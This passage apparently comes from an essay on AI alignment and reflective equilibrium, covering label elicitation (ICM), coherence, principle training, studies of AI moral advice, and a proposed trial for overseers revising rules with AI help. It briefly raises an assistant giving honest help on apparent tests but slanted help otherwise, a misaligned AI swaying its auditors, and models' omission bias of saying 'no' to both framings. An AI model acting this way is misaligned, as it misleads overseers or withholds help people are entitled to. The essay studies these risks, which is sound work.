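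5. After many rounds, train the model on the resulting labels.

Step 3 determines which label changes. If two different answers to one sum are both labelled "true", the program compares the scores for keeping the first, keeping the second and keeping neither. Older labels have no priority, so one new label can overturn several old ones. The formal model of reflective equilibrium gives a person credit for keeping their initial commitments, but ICM starts from random labels and gives no credit for keeping them. In ICM, what the language model learned in pretraining takes the place of those initial commitments.

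On questions about common misconceptions and on school mathematics, ICM did as well as training on correct labels. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from crowd workers. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results this good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

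They also built a task that the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because ordinary text doesn't connect good poetry with the sun. ICM could miss a correct moral verdict for the same reason if the verdict depended on a consideration that few people had written about.

### The most predictable set of answers

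Qiu and colleagues explain such results with a quantity they call coherence. They calculate it for a set of answers by multiplying the model's probability for the first answer by its probability for the second given the first, and so on, then taking the logarithm. If the order of the answers makes no difference, this is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole set.

In one example, a model is asked which sauces someone has on burgers and fries. It rates mustard as more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup as more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But it gives the combination of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries a probability of only 0.175. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, the highest of any combination, so it is the most coherent answer.

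On this account, several ways of improving a model without labels are close relatives:

- **Debate:** two copies of the model keep rewriting their arguments in reply to each other. Over many rounds this favours pairs of arguments with high joint probability.
- **Bootstrapping:** the model answers questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. This approximates the same search.
- **ICM:** each answer depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones, which gives a slightly different score.

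In debate, the result concerns which two arguments go well together, and a judge still has to decide which side is right. For a list of moral verdicts, though, the search determines the verdicts themselves.

The table uses the pond example, with (a) and the four unstated premises held fixed. Its second column gives hypothetical probabilities that a pretrained model might assign to what someone who accepts (a) would say about (b) and (c). The remaining columns show the result of ruling out the contradictory combination, raising the other probabilities to the power β, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Qiu and colleagues use β to control how strongly the search favours the most likely set.

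| Position | Pretrained probability | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (b) and (c) | 0.50 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Accept (b), reject (c) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| Reject (b), accept (c) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Reject both | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

The search ends with (b) accepted and (c) rejected. If more of the text had come from people Singer had persuaded, and the figures 0.28 and 0.16 had been swapped, it would have ended with (b) rejected. The only difference between the two cases is which position people wrote down more often.

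When β is 1, this is the same calculation a person makes when lowering their credences after finding a conflict, and Singer's position keeps about a third of the probability. When β is 10, Singer's position keeps almost none. A strong search therefore turns a modest majority into near certainty, which is harmless when the majority is right. Qiu and colleagues recommend a moderate β for a different reason: a search that narrows too quickly can get stuck before it has explored enough alternatives.

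The table also assumes that something has ruled out accepting both (b) and (c), although accepting both is the most likely position. Many people hold all three commitments, so a model that predicts people well should predict that they occur together. ICM's consistency check wouldn't catch the inconsistency among the three because it compares claims only two at a time. Catching it would require a check on whole groups of claims, like the one He and colleagues built.

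The most likely set of answers need not be the one that requires the fewest changes either. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and repeatedly resampled each answer given the others. The twelve scientific answers moved towards the style of the four emotional ones, which stayed much the same. After 2,048 rounds, one answer described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and that two others gave less consistent results.

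### What the accuracy guarantee is worth for values

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for someone who has *N* answers known to be correct. This person chooses the set of answers that best combines agreement with those *N* and a high probability under the model. With probability 1 − δ, the share of all the answers that are correct is at least

1 − √((2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*)

where *G* is 1.44 plus twice the number of bits it takes to describe the correct answers using the model's probabilities. Suppose the correct answers take 50 bits, which makes them as unlikely as calling fifty coin tosses in a row. With 10,000 known answers and δ at 0.05, at least 85% of the answers will be correct. With 1,000 known answers the figure is 54%, and with 200 the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing. If the correct answers take 500 bits because the model makes them much less likely,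 even 10,000 known answers only guarantee 55%.

They prove in their main theorem that a bound of this kind is highest for the model closest to the process that produced the data, which is why they recommend pretrained models. They warn that the result covers only the worst case, so another method could do better in typical cases, and they haven't compared the alternatives directly. They only conjecture, with an informal argument, that searching for coherence with no known answers amounts to the same thing, because pretraining has already served the purpose of the known answers.

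Nobody has a set of moral answers known to be correct, and pretraining text records what people have written about morality. The theory gives some reason to expect accuracy if "correct" means what those people would say, but if it means what is actually right, we also have to assume that they were mostly right.

Qiu and colleagues consider whether their method could settle on a coherent set of falsehoods, and reply that a model's pretrained knowledge makes most such sets improbable. They also argue that people eventually recognised defences of slavery as wrong because they were inconsistent with universal human rights. But a model trained on a slave-owning society's writings might well remove the inconsistency by denying that enslaved people had those rights, because those writings would often deny it. Qiu and colleagues accept that their method can fail if the truth is no more probable under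 the model than an average set of answers drawn from it. In mathematics, we can test for this failure by checking some answers.

Coherence does seem to help expose deliberate errors in mathematics. In another of their experiments, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deceptive solutions to small groups of related problems. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly, but the honest ones fitted together better as a group. One explanation is that a deceptive solution has to avoid any true statement that would expose it. Coherence is therefore worth looking for where a false claim has consequences that others can check. A well-off person who believes (b) is less constrained, because they can adjust their other moral beliefs to suit it.

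Qiu and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants coherence to favour good values could replace the pretrained model with one already trained to behave well. Bad conduct would then be improbable, so the model would give it up when values conflict. This seems workable, but the values it keeps would then depend on whoever decided which behaviour was good.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on moral questions with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. On a second benchmark, agreement for Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96% on everyday cases, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

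These figures measure agreement with people. The first benchmark is presented as a record of participants' views, not a standard of what is right. The second used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excluded cases on which too many disagreed. The results therefore suggest that pretrained models have learned common moral opinion quite well. They are weaker evidence about how models handle disputed cases, where someone checking for inconsistency most needs help.

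### Fixing the direction in advance

Developers can also decide beforehand which commitment a model should give up. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train a model to follow whatever written principles its users supply. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using the principles, and revises it if needed. Each training prompt comes with a random selection from 125 principles, such as "generate responses that are friendly", so that the model learns to apply principles in general instead of memorising one list.

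Five models were trained, then tested on principles that had not appeared in training. A second language model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that followed the principles better. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8% to 86.9% against models that were also instructed to criticise and revise their answers. But the judging model used the same principles, so these win rates measure how closely the models followed the principles and can't show whether any principle is mistaken.

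In this method, when a draft conflicts with a principle, the model changes the draft and keeps the principle. When two principles conflict, the model has to weigh them, so its earlier training influences the result. That training can also outweigh the principles altogether. Bell and colleagues found that supplying harmful principles did not appear to damage the models' existing safeguards.

Preference training gives priority to judgments about particular cases. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Since the reward model gives each answer a single number, it can't reproduce preferences that run in a circle. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores rank A above B and B above C, so they also rank A above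 C, which overrides the 55%. That was the smallest majority, but it may have been right, and nobody has to give a reason for overruling it.

The philosopher Matthew Brophy thinks principles and judgments about cases should each be open to revision in light of the other. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy 2025), he compares current alignment methods with reflective equilibrium, as Rawls and Daniels described it. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its answers according to a written list of principles. He says that it resembles reflective equilibrium but lacks a crucial part, because the list stays fixed. The model can interpret a principle flexibly, much as the US Supreme Court interprets the Constitution, but it can't amend one. Brophy would give principles a lot of weight but let firm judgments about cases,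 or well-supported theories from other fields, change them.

This would make it possible to correct a bad principle, which Reflect-Reasoning by itself does not. But it also brings back the choice that reflective equilibrium leaves open. Brophy says that no component has absolute priority and that we can compare rival equilibria by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. The formal simulations suggest that the result will depend heavily on how much weight each criterion gets. If the model itself proposes the amendments, its pretrained probabilities will influence which principles survive, much as they influence the labels in ICM. With a fixed list, people can at least read the principles and remove a bad one.

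## Checking revisions made by an overseer with AI help

Someone who doubts a written principle still has to decide whether the principle or the doubt is wrong. When the principle governs an AI system, an AI assistant will often help with that decision, and it can influence which commitment the person gives up.

### What the help changes

An assistant can help by searching for conflicts that a person would miss and by writing a better case for each repair than most people could, but its search can be uneven. In the earlier calculation, a second conflict involving (b) raised the chance that (b) is wrong from 0.37 to 0.75. If an assistant searches thoroughly for conflicts involving (b) but barely looks for conflicts involving (c), (b) will seem more likely to be wrong simply because it received more scrutiny. An overseer should therefore ask for an equally thorough search around every commitment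 in dispute.

The assistant can sway a decision by arguing, and it also chooses which example comes first and how to word the question. People who had just considered pushing the stranger off the footbridge rated turning the trolley a full point worse, so an assistant could sway a decision through its choice of first example without stating anything false.

### How far AI advice moves moral judgment

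In an early study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after its release in 2022, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking for a judgment on a trolley dilemma. The advice shifted judgments in both the switch and footbridge versions, and in the footbridge version it reversed the majority. Telling people that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

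Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify the adviser and the advice, so the results may not hold for less attentive readers. Every participant received advice, so the experiment measured how much judgments differed between people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved people from their own view.

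In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the arguments from some of the answers and left only the recommendation. The table gives the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
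| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no reliable difference. In the second row, the two groups' error rates average 50% whichever answer is correct, the same as tossing a coin. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and rationalise the choice afterwards. Consistent with this, among people who followed the advice, those who thought ChatGPT had written it found it more plausible than those who thought a moral adviser had, although the words were identical. But this was a five-minute survey about a stock dilemma, and an overseer with a week to make a real decision might read the arguments more carefully.

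In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons, which can improve a person's moral understanding, from deferring to the AI, which can stunt it. In their first study of everyday dilemmas, participants trusted human advisers more but found language models just as persuasive. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found ChatGPT's advice about as influential as an expert's, though some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their verdict on the switch dilemma after reading a model's counterargument, and 37% did so on the footbridge dilemma. These rates combine people the argument corrected with people it misled.

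An assistant that favours one moral theory can also shift its user towards that theory. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each version strengthened the matching tendency in its users. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Memory may explain some of this, because the dilemmas were the same each time.

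In the second study, 274 Americans also rated eleven proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The rule-based version increased people's attachment to rules, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for each policy. The other version had no comparable effect. These estimates measure only this indirect influence, not the total change in people's policy views. Still, an overseer who settles one conflict with a rule-based assistant may give rules more weight in the next, even when judging it alone.

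The best evidence on recent systems concerns politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to persuade participants of positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. When the AI systems were limited to messages of human length at human speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

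The advantage seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is somewhat reassuring for an overseer who will revisit the question, but a rule they rewrite on the day of the conversation may outlast the opinion that led them to rewrite it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could sway its auditors, but their participants were members of the public discussing policy, with nobody arguing the other side.

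### The adviser's own leanings

An assistant may bias an overseer's revisions in one direction without anyone intending it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, meaning a preference for not acting. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on it.

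These biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version that had only been pretrained had neither. Maier told Dolan that the studies didn't examine how users react to the advice, but the trolley experiments suggest that many would follow it.

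In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether to tell a friend to put an injured deer out of its misery, and the second asks whether to stop him when he is about to do it. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first case and dead in the second, so the answers reflect a preference for inaction rather than a view about the deer. The share of double "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. Most of the models were small or are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

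Gemini's low score also doesn't reflect a different problem, which is that it answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs. Prompts that made models consider moral principles before answering reduced double "no" answers but sometimes increased double "yes" answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

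When a rule conflicts with a verdict, keeping the rule usually looks like doing nothing, so a model with an omission bias may favour keeping it whatever its merits.

### Whether the help corrects values or deepens their errors

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed iterated amplification, is optimistic about human judgment assisted by AI. An overseer with AI help can consider far more objections than they could alone. Christiano has also argued that an AI that is really trying to help its overseer will help them notice its remaining faults, so an imperfect AI can steadily improve. Some ethicists have similar hopes for AI moral advisers. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant", which would question people about their reasons instead of giving them verdicts.

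The cryptographer Wei Dai doubts that people's values are robust enough for AI-assisted revision. In 2018 he compared people to machine-learning systems that behave well only on inputs like those they were trained on. Even a well-meaning AI could accidentally corrupt people's values by presenting options and arguments unlike anything those values developed to deal with, and a hostile AI could do so on purpose. Dai has also argued that we don't understand how people make philosophical progress, which makes it hard to check whether an AI is helping with it.

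The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a different difficulty in 2021. Different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, as Ngo also noted, which complicates the common claim that help brings someone closer to the values they would hold after ideal reflection. If they do, the person has to choose which process to trust, and can't justify that choice by pointing to where an ideal process would have led.

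These views differ mainly over whether the overseer's starting judgment is good enough to recognise an improvement. The experiments partly support Dai, since people adopted advice without noticing its influence and followed bare recommendations as readily as reasoned ones. But the participants had a single adviser and no way to check its advice. Christiano's proposal includes much more checking, so the results count against unchecked help more than against help in general. Refusing help isn't safe either, because a slaveholder thinking alone had many ways to hold on to his mistake.

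### A procedure for one conflict

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot in care homes under the written rule "never tell a user anything false". A woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, like the mother in the story by Nokhiz and colleagues, and the chatbot replies that he is at the grocery store. An overseer reads the answer and judges it acceptable, which conflicts with the rule. They could proceed as follows:

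1. Before asking an assistant anything, write down the commitments in conflict and a confidence in each.
2. Hold two separate deliberations, one starting from the rule and one from the case.
3. Give each possible repair its own advocate, with the same limit on words and claims.
4. Test the favoured repair on cases that nobody used in the argument.
5. Adopt it in a form that can be undone, and set a date for reviewing it.

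Say the overseer starts with a credence of 0.85 in the rule and 0.70 in the verdict. If the errors are independent, the conflict lowers these to 0.63 and 0.26, which favours keeping the rule. After an hour with the assistant, the overseer thinks the starting figures should have been 0.60 and 0.80. The same calculation now gives 0.23 and 0.62, which favours the verdict. The change may be justified, but the overseer has to state in the written record which argument caused it.

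One deliberation then begins with the purpose of the rule and what could happen without it, and only later turns to the woman. The other begins with the woman. Two people could each take one, or one person could do both on different days, with a fresh session each time. Each deliberation should ask both whether the chatbot should give this answer and whether the company should stop it from doing so. If the two end in different repairs, the starting point is influencing the result, and the overseer should treat the conflict as open. If they agree but both used the same model, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any leaning in the model affects both. Using models from different developers helps, as does having someone deliberate without AI.

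In the third step, one advocate defends the rule and another defends the verdict. A third might propose an exception for people who cannot retain the truth and would suffer each time they heard it. Each advocate might get 300 words and at most six factual claims, which someone checks before the overseer reads them. The limit on claims matters because persuasion seems to depend on how many claims are made, whether or not they are true. The defender of the rule could point out that the chatbot might have asked the woman to tell it about her husband, which is kind and requires no lie. This gives a reason to doubt the verdict, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

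For the fourth step, Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, propose examining a model's output across a series of similar but not identical scenarios. They are concerned with professions such as law, medicine and translation, whose duties can differ from general morality. A lawyer may be partisan for a client, for example, and a doctor may ask intrusive questions. Caring for people with dementia may likewise have standards that a general rule about honesty ignores. Someone other than the overseer could write these cases before the advocates begin:

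- The woman asks whether she should wait up for her husband tonight.
- She asks directly whether he is dead.
- A recently widowed man without dementia asks the chatbot to pretend that his wife is alive.
- The woman's son wants the chatbot to tell her that he has not sold her house.

The overseer judges each case without knowing which repair the case favours, then compares the judgments with what each repair implies. The proposed exception might well permit the lie about the house. If the overseer condemns that lie, the exception is too broad, because it considers whether the truth would distress the woman but not who gains from deceiving her.

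Finally, the company could try the revised rule in one home, with the families' agreement, and keep the old wording and the reasons for it. It should train a new model on the revised rule only later, since training is harder to reverse than an edit to a document. After several months, when most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation has probably faded, the company could review the rule. An overseer who still prefers the new rule then has a better reason to trust the preference, although they may simply be used to it.

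### A trial with planted errors

Each step addresses a known effect, but that doesn't show that together they improve revisions. A company could test this with conflicts whose answers it already knows, built from principles and verdicts that none of its staff dispute. In 50 conflicts it would plant a wrong verdict, such as that a chatbot may reveal a patient's diagnosis to a neighbour. In another 50 it would plant a wrong principle, such as a rule against mentioning any medicine, which would forbid telling someone where to buy aspirin. The overseer would see the principle and the verdict and have to drop one.

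Suppose an overseer with AI help resolves 100 conflicts between a verdict and a principle. The verdict is wrong in the first 50, and the principle is wrong in the second 50. The overseer drops the verdict in 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, so they are right 45 times and 20 times, or 65% of the time. The 65% score doesn't show their strong tendency to side with principles. They dropped the verdict in 75 conflicts, but it was wrong in only 50.

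Psychologists separate the ability to tell two situations apart from a tendency to favour one response. They convert each rate to a *z* value, the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. The rate of 0.90 for wrong verdicts becomes 1.28, and the rate of 0.60 for sound ones becomes 0.25. Then:

- Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the first minus the second: 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. It is zero for someone who can't tell the two kinds of conflict apart.
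- The criterion is minus the average of the two: −(1.28 + 0.25)/2 = −0.77. Here a negative value means a lean towards dropping verdicts, and zero means no lean.

With the same sensitivity and no lean, this overseer would be right about 70% of the time. The trial is more informative if the company also gives the overseer comparable conflicts without AI help, or with a different assistant. The other two rows below are invented for comparison.

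| Condition | Wrong verdicts dropped (of 50) | Sound verdicts dropped (of 50) | Right overall | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 33 | 17 | 66% | 0.82 | 0 |
| First assistant | 45 | 30 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Second assistant | 20 | 5 | 65% | 1.03 | +0.77 |

The first assistant made the overseer lean toward theory and the second made them lean toward intuition, but the overall scores changed little with either. A trial of this size can detect the lean but not the gain in sensitivity, because the 95% margin of error is about ±0.3 for the criterion and ±0.6 for *d′*.

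Whether the lean does harm depends on how often the verdict is wrong in real conflicts. If it is wrong in 80% of them, the overseer with the first assistant will be right 80% of the time. If it is wrong in only 20%, they will be right half the time. Without help they are right 66% of the time either way, so the first assistant helps only if verdicts are wrong in more than 52% of conflicts. A trial that plants equal numbers of each error can't measure how often verdicts are wrong in real conflicts, which is the old question of whether principles or case judgments deserve more trust.

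### Why a good score may not carry over to real values

The company can plant only errors that its staff already recognise, so the trial leaves out any mistakes the staff share, and those may matter most. Slaveholders designing such a trial might have planted as an error the principle that nobody may own another person, and they would have marked an overseer correct for dropping it.

Planted errors are also easier to give up than real ones. An overseer gains nothing by keeping a planted rule against mentioning aspirin and hasn't arranged their life around it. A well-off overseer benefits from keeping (b), and many of their other beliefs may have adapted to it. In a real conflict, both commitments may also be wrong, or a good distinction may save both, but the trial rewards only picking one as the error.

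The assistant's help may be less useful outside the trial for a similar reason. If the planted errors violate common opinion, an assistant can find them by knowing what most people think, but this won't help when common opinion is wrong. An assistant with its own aims might also give honest help on conflicts that look like tests and slanted help on the others.

A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. An overseer who misses errors that everyone else recognises, or who favours a different side when given a different assistant, is unlikely to do better on harder conflicts. The company could make the trial more realistic by using commitments that had real support in a profession before it abandoned them, such as the belief that doctors should hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. But the overseer and the assistant will both have learned which side won, so the trial would still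 partly test their memory.
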